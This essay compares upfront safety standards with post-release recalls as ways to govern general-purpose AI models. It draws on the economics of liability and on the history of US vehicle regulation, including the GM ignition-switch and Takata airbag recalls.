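# Recalls or upfront standards: how to govern AI systems once they are in use

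## Acting before release and acting after it

Governments control dangerous products at two points. Before a product goes on sale, a regulator can require it to meet a standard. Once people are using it, a regulator can order the maker to repair it, disable it or take it back. Most regulated industries face both kinds of control, in varying proportions. A new medicine needs a regulator's permission before pharmacies can stock it, whereas an American carmaker certifies its own cars and must fix them if a defect appears later. Since 2023, lawmakers have faced the same choice over general-purpose AI models, the European Union's term for models that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products.

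In the summer of 2000, Williams-Sonoma, an American kitchenware chain, learned that a small propane grill it had been selling was defective. Two customers had been unable to turn off the gas, though the grill had not yet injured anyone (Spier, 2011, *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*). A standard could in principle have caught the fault before the first sale, for example by requiring a test on a few samples to check that the valve still closed after several thousand turns. By that summer, the company could only recall the grills. It traced the nearly 1,000 buyers through credit card records, offered each the $200 purchase price plus a $50 gift certificate, and got back all but two of the grills.

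Recalls seldom go as well as the one by Williams-Sonoma, which had received a complaint before anyone was hurt and knew who its customers were. When the BernzOMatic Company began recalling a gas heater in 1987, carbon monoxide from the heaters had already killed almost forty people. The company offered $250 for a heater that had sold for $35, but more than 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters stayed in household use, by an estimate that Spier cites.

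### The forms each tool takes

An upfront standard is a requirement that a product must meet before release. Legal systems differ mainly in who checks that the product meets it. Under premarket approval, a regulator decides whether the product may go on sale, using evidence that the maker supplies. A grill maker, for example, would send its valve test results to an agency and wait for a decision. Under type approval, an authority tests and approves a design before any copies go on sale. The grill maker would submit a sample and, once it passed, could build any number of grills to that design. Self-certification requires the least work from the state, because the maker itself declares that its product meets the standard and no regulator has to approve it before sale.

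Premarket approval delays good products as well as bad ones while the regulator reviews them. Self-certification delays an honest maker very little, but it relies on trust, because a mistaken or dishonest declaration is discovered only if somebody checks it afterwards.

That checking is called post-market surveillance, which means collecting and analysing reports of harm and failure after release, even if there are only two complaints about a gas valve. The maker or the regulator then has to judge from the reports whether the product has a defect, meaning a flaw serious enough in law to require a remedy, whether or not the product broke any standard. The people who write a standard for grills cannot list every way a grill might fail, so a power to act on defects covers the failures they did not foresee.

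A withdrawal stops further supply of a product but leaves alone the copies that users already have. A recall also deals with those copies, by repairing, replacing, disabling or taking them back. If Williams-Sonoma had only withdrawn the grill from sale, customers would have kept nearly 1,000 grills with bad valves. The completion rate, which is the share of recalled products that receive the remedy, was above 99% for the grill.

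With software, the remedy is often a mandated update, in which the regulator requires the maker to change the program. If the maker can send the change remotely, it is called an over-the-air update. A company that runs the program on computers it controls can also do a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier version of its model or settings. Many AI models can be rolled back because they are hosted, meaning they run on the provider's or a cloud company's computers and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface (API). Other developers publish open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. Recalling a downloaded model is more like recalling the gas heater, since users hold the copies.

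### Orders, lawsuits and fines

After an accident, a maker may also have to pay damages or a fine. Damages go to a person whom the product has hurt. The victim has to sue, show that the product caused the injury and, where the law requires negligence, show that the maker took too little care. A fine goes to the state, usually as a penalty for breaking a rule. The prospect of either can make a firm more careful, but a firm can pay both without recalling any faulty units.

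A recall order applies to the units themselves. A regulator can issue one before anyone is injured, even if the maker broke no rule and took reasonable care. But a recall doesn't compensate people for their injuries. Someone burned by a grill in June gets only a refund on the grill from a recall in July, and still has to sue for compensation for the burn.

### When rules should act before harm

The economic theory of this choice first dealt with damages suits and later added recalls. Its usual starting point is Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which identifies four factors that determine whether society should regulate an activity in advance or let injured people sue afterwards.

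One factor is whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risks. If the firm does, liability works better, because it leaves safety decisions to the firm and makes it pay for the harm that results. If the regulator knows more, perhaps because it sees data from a whole industry, a rule works better. Another factor is whether the injurer could pay. A company with $1 million in assets loses no more from a $100 million disaster than from a $1 million one, so it has no financial reason to guard against the difference. The threat of damages is also weak when a firm is likely to escape suit because victims are scattered, fall ill decades later, or cannot tell whose product hurt them.

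The remaining consideration is administrative cost, which is usually lower under liability. A regulator must inspect careful and careless firms alike, while courts act only after an accident. But each case is expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) estimate that legal expenses average more than a dollar for every dollar that victims of product accidents receive.

Shavell thought existing practice broadly fitted this scheme. Societies leave typical torts, such as a neighbour's carelessness, mainly to the courts, and directly regulate significant hazards to health and the environment.

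A companion model, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expresses the argument in symbols. A firm spends x on care, has an accident with probability p(x), and does damage m if the accident happens. Society wants the x that makes x + p(x)m as small as possible. Now suppose that the firm has assets y and that victims sue with probability q. Its own expected cost is then

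x + p(x) · q · min(m, y)

so it plans as though the damage were only q times the smaller of m and y. To take some invented figures, a firm that could do $10 million of damage, owns $4 million and faces an even chance of suit will take the care appropriate to a $2 million accident.

Regulation fails for a different reason. The regulator in the model cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all, at the level that suits the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Using both tools corrects some of each error, because the standard sets a minimum and the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous firms above it. Shavell showed that this minimum can be lower than the standard needed under regulation alone. But if firms have few enough assets, or a good enough chance of escaping suit, liability pushes none of them above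 the minimum, and regulation alone does just as well. This limit matters for very large risks.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also argued for using liability and regulation together, but for different reasons. ("Ex ante" means before the event and "ex post" after it.) Economists had mostly treated the two as substitutes and recommended the cheaper one, although governments constantly used both. An American drug company, for example, must test a drug before it can get a licence and can still be sued over it later.

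Their argument requires only that a firm not know, when it chooses its precautions, where a court will later draw the line between care and negligence. It applies even if firms can pay for the harm they cause and every victim sues. In the working paper behind the article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) wrote the firm's expected cost as the cost of precaution plus the expected accident damage multiplied by the chance that a court will find the precaution inadequate. Extra precaution reduces both the damage and that chance. If the court's standard is fairly predictable, spending a little more makes a firm nearly certain to avoid liability, so firms tend to take too much precaution. If the standard could fall almost anywhere, spending more does little to protect a firm from liability, and firms take too little precaution. They used car accidents as an example of a predictable standard and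 genetic engineering, a new technology, as an example of an unpredictable one.

A minimum standard helps where firms would otherwise take too little care, but makes matters worse where they already take too much. In the model, no court requires less care than the regulator's minimum, so the firm can no longer hope for a very lenient judge and takes more care. Where both the standard and the threat of suit should be used, the minimum should be below the level of care society wants, because the threat leads firms to take the additional care. In a comment with the same title, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needed one further premise, which they considered mild, and supplied it.

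### What changes when the later tool is a recall

Some of this reasoning applies directly to recalls, which still depend on the maker having money. Repairs generally cost less than claims for deaths, so more firms can afford them, but a bankrupt company may have nobody left to make them. Recalls do not require victims to trace their injuries to a source, however, because a regulator can act on a pattern across thousands of users.

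A court looks at an injury that has already happened, but a recall is useful only if somebody notices the defect while people are still using the product. The maker is best placed to notice it but may prefer not to. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argued that a recall works as a public confession, which draws the attention of victims, lawyers and juries and prompts suits over past harm that might otherwise never have been filed. Although the label of the cholesterol drug Baycol already carried a warning, the drug had attracted no suits before its recall. It attracted close to 15,000 within a year afterwards. In Ben-Shahar's model, heavier liability therefore makes firms recall later and less often than they should, and spend too little on finding out whether a suspected risk is real.

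The leading illustration is Vioxx, a painkiller that the drug company Merck launched in 1999. Tentative studies soon pointed to a heart risk, but Merck kept selling the drug, with new warnings on the label, until a further study confirmed the danger in September 2004. This timeline fits the theory but does not establish that Merck waited because it feared lawsuits. Still, the incentive is plausible enough to justify giving regulators their own surveillance data and the power to order a recall, so that the decision is not left to the company that could be sued.

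*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) asks whether firms or regulators should investigate a product's potential harms. A firm can investigate before release, but only with money and staff that it would otherwise spend on making the product work. A regulator can investigate after release, at its own expense. Figueroa and colleagues conclude that the job should go mainly to whichever can do it more cheaply, which they think means regulators in aerospace and firms in digital platforms. However, the mix of fines, bans and investigations that leads the regulator to act efficiently also removes the firm's reason to investigate, because finding a harm can only bring the firm a fine. The model covers products that are hard to modify after release, so it fits asbestos better than software that its maker can patch.

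A recall also relies on the user to act, a weakness that liability lacks. The owner of a grill that seems to work has much less reason to send it back than an injured person has to go to a lawyer. Spier cites estimates that owners never get a third of recalled vehicles fixed, and that far more toys, appliances and child car seats go unrepaired.

The law on damages also affects recalls, and it is hard to get right. In *Product Recall and Liability*, Hua considered owners who ignore a recall and are then hurt. If they can sue exactly as before, the recall saves the firm less than it should, and the firm recalls too rarely or pays owners too little for their trouble. If they lose the right to sue, more of them return the product, but this makes the recall more expensive, which may also discourage the firm from issuing one.

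Repairs also carry risks for owners that don't appear in the maker's accounts. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, complained that the US vehicle safety regulator had estimated the costs of its standards in detail but had hardly done so for its recalls. McDonald was a lawyer for Volkswagen's American arm, and so not a neutral observer, but made a fair point about travel. If 30 million owners a year each drive 20 miles to have a repair done, some will die on the way. McDonald put the number at about four, but the mileage and fatality rate in the article give nearly nine. Over-the-air updates avoid this risk because owners don't have to make the trip.

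Easy remedies may also lead to worse products. In Spier's model, a firm that can buy back dangerous units later has less reason to design safe ones at the start, and buyers who expect a warning will pay less for safety. Similarly, Chen and Hua (2012), in *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability*, found that beyond some point, more liability can lead a firm to repair more after sale and invest less before it. Spier found, however, that a duty to warn after sale gave the best overall outcome despite giving the weakest incentive for safe design, because people stopped using the products that turned out to be dangerous. That result depends on people hearing the warning in time.

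### A formula for the harm from a defect

A simple formula brings detection, remedy and completion together:

H = hN[(D + R) + (1 − c)L]

H is the total harm from the defect. Each of the N units in use causes h injuries a day on average. D is the number of days until someone detects the defect, and R is the number of further days until the remedy reaches users. The completion rate is c, and L is the number of days people would keep using the product after the remedy arrives. Every unit is dangerous during the first D + R days. Afterwards, only the unrepaired share, 1 − c, does harm. The formula assumes that all units go into use on the same day, that the daily risk is constant and that everyone who gets the remedy gets it at the same time.

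In the illustrative figures below, hN is 0.1, or one injury every ten days across all the units, D + R is 360 days, and L is 3,000 days. The completion rate is 0.67, roughly that of US vehicle recalls.

| Case | Calculation | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.1 × (360 + 3,000) | 336 |
| Recall with a completion rate of 0.67 | 0.1 × (360 + 0.33 × 3,000) | 135 |
| Pre-release test that catches the defect 60% of the time | 0.4 × 336 | about 134 |
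| Test and recall together | 0.4 × 135 | 54 |
| Hosted service, fixed everywhere in 11 days | 0.1 × 11 | about 1 |
| Downloaded copies that nobody updates | 0.1 × (360 + 3,000) | 336 |

The results for the test and the other pre-release cases are averages over many possible defects, since a test either catches a given defect or misses it. The recall and the test come out almost equal by coincidence. If the recall's completion rate were 0.9, it would leave 66 injuries, and a test would have to catch the defect about 80% of the time to match it. If the rate were 0.2, a test could match the recall by catching the defect less than 20% of the time.

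Completion matters more here than speed. The recall prevents hNcL = 201 injuries. Each extra percentage point of completion prevents three more, while issuing the remedy a month earlier prevents only two more.

The two AI cases are at opposite ends of the table. For the hosted service, a fast repair leaves so little harm that testing before release adds almost nothing, and a long delay for testing would be hard to justify. The publisher cannot change downloaded copies on other people's machines, so a recall achieves nothing if users do not act, and even a mediocre test is worth more.

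The figure of 54 for both tools together is probably too low. A test is likely to catch the obvious defects and miss the obscure ones, but the formula assumes that the missed defects are as easy to find later as any others. It also leaves out the cost of testing and the benefits that people forgo while they wait for a good product.

Its most serious limit is the assumption that injuries occur at a steady rate. If a defect does nothing for 29 days and then injures 1,000 people on the thirtieth, a recall prompted by those injuries comes too late to prevent any of them. A test before release with a 60% chance of catching the flaw would prevent 600 on average. A recall also cannot undo irreversible harm. If a faulty program publishes people's medical records, its maker can repair every copy the next day, but the records will still be public. Only a safeguard in place before release can prevent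 large, sudden or irreversible harm that occurs before D has passed.

Warning signs can sometimes shorten D enough to help. The grill could have exploded suddenly, but two stuck valves revealed the danger first. A regulator that collects reports of near misses as well as injuries has some chance of acting in time, provided the hazard produces near misses.

How expensive a decision is to undo also affects how strict the entry test should be. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) models activities that people keep learning about after release and that can stop if enough bad news accumulates. It concludes that if a regulator does require authorisation, the test should be lenient. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies the harder situation in which the important facts emerge only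 once the activity is under way and reversing it is expensive. Its example is a merger, where the authorities learn the effect on competition after the companies have combined.

A limited trial is one way to learn about a system without exposing the whole public to it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or must go through a supervised trial. The regulator would then use the results of any trial to release or withdraw the algorithm. In the formula, a trial keeps N small during D. That helps when harm grows with the number of users, but much less when a single user could cause all of it.

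## US vehicle safety turns from standards to recalls, from 1966

The United States has regulated cars with both standards and recalls for sixty years. In 1966, road crashes killed 50,894 people, or 5.5 for every 100 million miles driven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017). Only state governments set rules for brakes, headlamps and windscreen wipers, and they often took them from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional association. The campaigner Ralph Nader had just argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that cars were needlessly dangerous and that a federal agency should regulate the industry. Both houses of Congress then voted unanimously for the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, according to Canis's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2021). The agency that enforces the Act has been called the National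 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970.

The Act directed the agency to write safety standards for new vehicles, which now cover dozens of features from seat belts to door latches. It relies on self-certification rather than premarket approval, so the maker tests its own cars and fixes a label to the frame of the driver's door. NHTSA later buys some cars from dealers and tests them. If a model fails, the agency can order a recall.

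Makers also have to notify owners if they or the agency find a defect that affects safety. The original Act required only this notice, so owners could still have to pay for the repair. Since Congress amended the Act in 1974, makers have had to provide the remedy free of charge.

### The steps of a recall

Many recalls begin with complaints, which owners make to NHTSA by telephone or online. After a much-publicised recall of Ford Explorers and their Firestone tyres, Congress passed a law in 2000 that also requires manufacturers to send the agency data on suspected defects, injuries and deaths. The agency can then look for patterns without waiting for owners to complain.

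NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation reviews this material and decides whether to open an investigation. If the investigators find a safety defect, they recommend that the maker recall the vehicles. Most makers comply, and the agency can order a recall if one refuses. A maker that discovers a defect itself must tell NHTSA within five working days, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress.

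The maker must then write to every registered owner by first-class post within 60 days, even if it has no remedy yet, and write again when the remedy is ready. One of the maker's dealers repairs the car. Every quarter the maker reports to NHTSA how many vehicles it has repaired, and the agency can require further letters if the number is low. The agency cannot make owners respond to the letters. Federal law forbids dealers to sell a new car under recall, and rental companies to rent out a recalled car, until it is repaired, but used-car dealers may sell recalled cars unrepaired.

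Manufacturers tend to take longer to provide a remedy when a recall is large. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) shows that 79% of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the vehicles. For about 31 million vehicles, the remedy took more than six months, often because the manufacturer had to design a new part or its suppliers could not produce enough parts.

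### From writing rules to ordering recalls

At first, NHTSA mainly wrote rules. By 1976 it and its predecessors had issued about 50 standards, some requiring devices that carmakers had not planned to install and did not expect to increase sales. The agency then issued standards more slowly and turned to recalls. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), attribute the change to "legal culture", by which they mean the combined signals from courts, Congress and the White House about which kinds of regulation were acceptable. They argue that this culture made it hard to adopt general rules for future cars but easy to recall existing ones.

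NHTSA's first setback came in 1972, when it lost three major court cases in a row. The most damaging was *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, which concerned a standard for passive restraints, devices such as airbags that protect people who are not wearing a seat belt. A federal appeals court rejected most of Chrysler's objections but sent the standard back because the agency had not described its crash-test dummies precisely enough. The Act called for objective standards, which the court took to mean that a test repeated under identical conditions must be able to give an identical result. In *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, Coglianese (2013) told a Senate subcommittee that NHTSA had little reason to expect to lose over the dummies.

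Two later rulings required NHTSA to justify its rules more fully. In *Paccar* (1978), another appeals court struck down the main parts of a braking standard for heavy lorries, which in practice had forced makers to fit antilock systems. Early systems had caused problems on the road, and the court wanted better evidence that they were reliable before the agency could require them. *State Farm* (1983) arose after the Reagan administration cancelled the passive-restraint standard and insurers sued. The Supreme Court held that NHTSA had acted unlawfully because it had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The ruling was a victory for supporters of the standard, but it also confirmed that the agency would have to defend every choice it made about a rule, including a decision to drop one.

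Judges required much less proof from NHTSA in recall cases. In 1975 an appeals court considered wheels that had broken on General Motors (GM) pickup trucks, which GM blamed on owners overloading the trucks. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including overloading that the maker could have foreseen. NHTSA did not have to identify what was wrong with the metal or the design. It could use the broken wheels as evidence, whereas to defend a standard it had to predict how cars not yet built would perform.

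The figures that Mashaw and Harfst gathered in the 1980s fit this account. They found that the agency had produced 90% of its rules before 1974. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to 33 million in 1971–75 and more than 39 million in 1976–80. In some of the later years, makers recalled more cars than they sold.

Rulemaking revived around 2000, mostly because Congress ordered it, but Mashaw and Harfst argue that the new rules were of a different kind. Most required carmakers to fit every new car with equipment that many already had. One of their examples is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It first became standard across a make in 1998, and NHTSA did not require it on all new cars until the 2012 model year. The agency also came to rely on voluntary agreements. In 2016 it persuaded 20 carmakers to put automatic emergency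 braking on nearly all new passenger vehicles by 2022, and its head at the time said a formal rule would have taken longer. These methods kept the agency out of court, but carmakers might have fitted much of the equipment anyway.

Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes the claim that NHTSA retreated from rules at all. The agency's safety standards took up 218 pages of the federal code in 1976 and 572 in 2002. In 2002 dollars, they added an average of $268 to the cost of a car between 1968 and 1978, and $760 between 1991 and 2001. NHTSA estimates that the technologies they required saved 1,373 lives a year in the earlier period and 14,142 in the later one. Coglianese adds that any slowdown has other plausible causes, such as smaller budgets, waning public support and having fewer standards left to write after the first 50 basic ones.

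Some of these measures do not test the claim very well. The cost per car and the lives saved reflect every standard in force, including those from the 1960s, and old standards save more lives as cars built before them leave the road. Both figures could therefore have risen even if the agency had written no new rules. Coglianese's list of individual rules is better evidence. In 1995 alone, NHTSA issued a standard for antilock brakes on lorries, with an estimated cost of more than $600 million a year, and another on head injuries that cost about as much. An agency that had given up rulemaking would not have issued them. But the list is compatible with the milder claim Mashaw and Harfst made in 2017, that the courts and Congress changed the kind of rule the agency was willing to write.

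Coglianese also points out that the recall totals exaggerate how active the agency was, because they include the many recalls that makers start themselves. NHTSA's records partly support this. From 2005 to 2025, it classed only 13% of vehicle recalls as ones it had influenced, but those recalls were much larger than the rest and covered 39% of the recalled vehicles. The law also played some part in the recalls of the other 61%, since a maker that finds a defect and does not disclose it can face a penalty.

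### What the standards achieved

An NHTSA study that Canis cites estimated that 31 safety technologies associated with the federal standards saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of them. Energy-absorbing steering assemblies came next with about 80,000, and frontal airbags and improved door locks accounted for about 42,000 each. The study estimated that an occupant's risk of death was 56% lower in 2012 than in 1960.

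The estimate measures the effect of the technologies, only part of which is due to the standards. Some makers fitted stability control more than a decade before they had to, so it would have saved lives without any rule. Seat belts also depended on state law, saving about 800 lives a year until many states let police fine people for not wearing them, and about 6,000 a year afterwards. The overall death rate fell from 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.13 in 2015 because of better roads and emergency medicine as well as better cars. Mashaw and Harfst conclude from NHTSA's own research that much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

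McDonald goes further and argues that the agency's focus on vehicles distracted the country from driver behavior. Australia and Canada required people to wear seat belts in the 1970s and 1980s, but no American state did so until New York in 1984. McDonald cites estimates that a belt reduces a driver's risk of death by 42% and an airbag by only 8%. If those estimates are right, the long fight over passive restraints was about the less effective device. Still, seat belt laws depended on the federal standard that had put belts in cars.

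Even on cautious assumptions, the standards look worth their cost. The White House budget office estimated that the major rules NHTSA issued between 2002 and 2012 cost $5.2 billion to $10.1 billion a year and brought benefits of $13.1 billion to $22.3 billion, according to Coglianese. Their main weakness is that they take effect slowly, because a standard applies only to new cars, and the average car or light truck on American roads in 2019 was almost 12 years old. In 2012, when stability control became compulsory, only 22% of the light vehicles in use had it. A recall can reach the other 78%, but only to correct a defect, not to add a safety device that the car was never meant to have.

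### The General Motors ignition switch and late detection

GM's ignition switch shows how long it can take to detect a defect, even with a reporting law in force. The switch in several of its small cars turned too easily and could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. When it did, the engine shut down, the power steering and power brakes stopped working, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

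GM discovered the ignition switch problem in 2001, a year before it put the switch into production, according to Gardner Business Media's *GM to Pay $900 Million to Settle Criminal Probe into Ignition Switch Recall*. NHTSA's defects office first considered the cars' airbag failures as a possible safety problem in 2007 but decided not to investigate, as Work Truck reported in *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*. GM began the recall in February 2014, and it eventually covered about 2.6 million cars worldwide. An investigation in 2007 could have brought the recall forward by as much as seven years.

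Part of the delay was deliberate. In *United States v. General Motors*, Justice Department prosecutors said GM had failed to disclose the defect to NHTSA from the spring of 2012 until the recall and had misled consumers about it. GM agreed to pay $900 million, and the government deferred the prosecution. NHTSA also imposed a civil penalty of $35 million, the most the law then allowed.

NHTSA missed the pattern in 2007, five years before the period that the prosecutors described, so concealment does not explain that failure. In a review of its own conduct, the agency acknowledged that it had not fully understood how the airbags in GM's cars worked, had not pursued other explanations that people inside and outside the agency suggested, and had not followed up trends in its own data. It also said that GM had withheld information about engineering changes and that the agency had failed to hold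 the company to account for poor answers. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, told the Senate that the defects office favoured cases that were likely to end in a recall, and so did much of its investigating before it formally opened a case. Such a policy saves effort on false alarms, but it makes the office less likely to pursue a defect whose cause nobody has yet worked out.

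The number of deaths was also long uncertain. GM at first knew of 13, as Autoblog (2015) reported. It then hired the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg to run an uncapped compensation fund, which received 4,343 claims. Feinberg's office rejected 91% and accepted 399, including 124 for deaths, according to Fortune (2015). The fund paid $594.5 million, with at least $1 million for each family that had lost someone, as CNN Money (2015) reported.

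The count of 124 is the best available, but it came from a compensation scheme that aimed to pay quickly. Feinberg's lawyers did no technical evaluation of the crashes and did not consider whether drivers had been careless. Another factor, such as alcohol or an unworn seat belt, may have contributed in 61% of the accepted claims, so some of the 124 might have died even if the switch had worked properly. Still, the gap between 13 and 124 suggests that a maker and a regulator may know little about the harm from a defect when the crashes look like ordinary accidents.

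### Completion rates and the Takata airbags

Average recall completion rates have not improved steadily. For recalls that began between 2014 and 2024, they ranged from 61.5% to 73.4%, with the highest rate in 2024. NHTSA normally measures the rate after at least five quarters of reports, so some owners may still get the repair later. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) identifies vehicle age as the main reason for low rates.

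| Recalls | Completion rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All carmakers, 2010–2014 | 67% | Canis |
| All vehicles, 2012–2022, weighted average | 65.8% | NHTSA |
| All vehicles, 2024 | 73.4% | NHTSA |
| Vehicles up to three years old | about 87% | NHTSA |
| Recalls of fewer than 10,000 vehicles, 2013–2015 | 67% | Congressional Research Service |
| Recalls of more than a million vehicles, 2013–2015 | 49% | Congressional Research Service |

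The maker's dealers service new cars and know who owns them, but older cars change hands and go to independent garages. In older recalls, as many as 30% of the unrepaired vehicles get a new owner or address each year. One maker found that around 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been receiving its letters. Owners who know about a recall but skip the repair most often cite inconvenience, which about 40% gave as their main reason in two surveys. Completion rates are lower for other products, because nobody has to register them. For child seats, tyres and other equipment under recall in 2024, the rates ranged from 12.3% to 57.3%.

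The largest recall in American history involved all these difficulties. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that could explode in a crash and throw metal fragments at the people in the front seats. The recall grew to 67 million airbags in cars from 19 makers. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that makers had repaired only about 6% of the recalled cars by November 2014, though some had been under recall for years. There were not enough replacement inflators, and Takata argued that extending the recall to the whole country could lead to deaths by worsening the shortage in the places that most needed parts.

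NHTSA responded with powers it rarely uses. Under a 2015 settlement, Takata had to pay for an independent monitor, and the agency made carmakers repair the most dangerous cars first. Ordinary recall letters had not worked well. Interviews showed that many owners thought the airbag might just fail to inflate, and did not know it could throw shrapnel at them. The monitor recommended words such as "kill" and "explode". Carmakers telephoned owners, sent mechanics to their homes and knocked on doors. In one trial of door-to-door visits, nearly half the registration records were wrong. Letters with the logo of the state motor vehicle department brought in two to three times as many cars as letters from the carmaker alone.

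These efforts worked, especially for the most dangerous vehicles. NHTSA had told owners of some 2006 Ford Rangers not to drive them. It reported that the completion rate for those trucks rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% that October. The rate for the whole recall was almost 80% by 2024, well above the usual level for vehicles of that age.

The remaining fifth came to more than 4.8 million vehicles twelve years after the main recall began, according to the trade newsletter Dealership Guy (*Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced*). Some of them have killed people since. One death in Kentucky involved a 2002 Accord that Honda had recalled in 2011. Honda had tried more than 300 times to reach the owner (Claims Journal, *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag*, 2022). By September 2024, NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States (Claims Journal, 2024).

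Australia did better by putting pressure on owners. It refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and its completion rate reached 99.9%. Germany also withdraws the registration of cars whose owners ignore a recall. Such measures work only where the state can find the owner and refuse to renew a licence, which is possible for cars but not for most products. They also shift some of the cost of the maker's mistake to the owner, who may lose a day's pay to get the repair done.

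Publicity increases recall repairs even without compulsion. The American Marketing Association's *Regulating Product Recall Compliance in the Digital Age* (2021) estimates that an online campaign by the regulator added an average of 20,712 repairs per recall in its first year, excluding airbag recalls, where the effect was larger. The average vehicle recall between 2005 and 2025 covered only about 36,500 vehicles, so the estimate probably reflects a sample of larger recalls.

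### Whether recalls reduce accidents

A high completion rate saves lives only if the defects were dangerous. NHTSA's advisory council observed in 1976 that nobody knew whether the benefits of recalls justified their cost, and McDonald complained in 2009 that this was still true. At NHTSA's figure of $100 per vehicle, makers were spending about $3 billion a year on recalls, not counting damage to their reputations. Some of that money went on trivial defects. GM once recalled vans because the seat-belt reminder chime stopped a fraction of a second too soon. In 2017, Mashaw and Harfst wrote that recalls had "no demonstrable systemic effect" on vehicle safety.

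At least one econometric study, *Do vehicle recalls reduce the number of accidents?* (2011), found that they do. Bae and Benítez-Silva combined accident records with recall data. The accident records covered different drivers each year, so the economists grouped drivers by car model and followed the groups over time, a method known as a synthetic panel. They found that when a model's recall rate rose by 10%, its accidents fell by between 0.78% and 1.6%. An earlier version of the paper (Benítez-Silva and Bae, 2005) put the fall at around 2%.

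Some details support the view that the repairs reduced accidents. The effect was stronger for recalls that the researchers classed as hazardous, and stronger for accidents with injuries than for those that only damaged property. Vehicle models with higher repair completion rates also had fewer accidents in the years after a recall. These patterns would be less likely if the repairs had no effect.

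The size of the effect is harder to believe. McDonald reports that the 2005 version implied 20% fewer crashes among cars that had the repair. Studies of crash causes consistently find that vehicle faults matter much less often than driver mistakes or road conditions. If defects contribute to only a small share of crashes, even a perfect recall could hardly prevent a fifth of all crashes. The repaired cars may have crashed less because owners who respond to recalls are more careful, or because mechanics noticed other problems, such as worn brakes, during the repair. The later estimates are smaller and more plausible, but they use the same method and have the same problem.

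Insurance claims allow a narrower and cleaner comparison. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurer-funded research body, studied vehicles with defects that could cause fires. These vehicles had 23% more fire claims than others before the recalls and 12% more afterwards, according to Insurance Journal's *How seriously should a vehicle owner take a recall notice?* (2014). The recalls therefore removed about half of the extra risk. The institute suggested that owners who ignored the notices might account for the rest.

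Halving the extra risk made little difference in absolute terms, because fires are rare. Vehicles up to eight years old had about 2.6 claims a year for non-crash fires per 10,000 insured. A drop equal to 11% of that rate means roughly one fewer claim each year for every 35,000 vehicles. If each vehicle cost its maker $100 and stayed on the road for another ten years, makers would spend about $350,000 for each fire claim they prevented. That average conceals large differences between defects, but it suggests why national statistics might show no effect from recalls even if many of them work, because most defects injure few people and 30,000 or more people die on American roads each year for other reasons.

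### People outside the car

American vehicle regulation has mostly protected the people who buy cars. Mashaw and Harfst describe NHTSA's recall work as enforcing implied warranties, the promise in any sale that the product is fit for its purpose. A pickup truck with a tall, blunt front may work perfectly for its owner and still be more likely to kill a pedestrian. The owner has no reason to complain, and defect investigations usually start with owners' complaints.

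In *The Road to Transportation Justice* (2022), Saylor argues more broadly that the same bias affects the standards. In 2003 a Senate committee heard that sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and pickups posed two dangers, each killing about 2,000 people a year. The vehicles rolled over easily, which mainly endangered their own occupants, and they did great damage to smaller cars. In a head-on crash between a pickup and a car, the people in the car were 6.2 times as likely to die as those in the pickup. In a side-impact crash, they were 26 times as likely to die.

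Buyers could protect themselves from rollovers by choosing a vehicle with stability control, but they had no selfish reason to protect strangers in other cars. By that reasoning, collisions with smaller cars needed a rule more than rollovers did. Congress instead ordered a standard on rollovers, which NHTSA completed within a year and a half. For collisions with smaller cars, the agency accepted voluntary industry standards. A government evaluation credited these with reducing deaths by an average of 8% up to 2010, but found a 5% increase for pickups. In 2016 an SUV was still 28% more likely than a car to kill the occupants of a car it hit, and a pickup was 158% more likely.

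Pedestrians have had even less protection. NHTSA's researchers had identified the danger from vehicle fronts by the mid-1970s, but Saylor found that the agency repeatedly postponed rules on it and finally dropped them. Pedestrian deaths rose by more than half in the decade to 2019, to over 6,500 a year. People outside the vehicle made up 20% of road deaths in 2000 and 34% in 2018.

Vehicle design explains only part of that rise. Canis cites an audit which found that between 2008 and 2018, pedestrian deaths rose by 68% in crashes involving SUVs and by 47% in those involving ordinary cars. The number of SUVs on the road also grew, and higher speeds contributed too. The auditors recommended that NHTSA decide whether to include tests of how well new cars protect pedestrians in its five-star safety ratings. Those ratings are advice to buyers, so the tests would help only if buyers cared about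 pedestrian safety.

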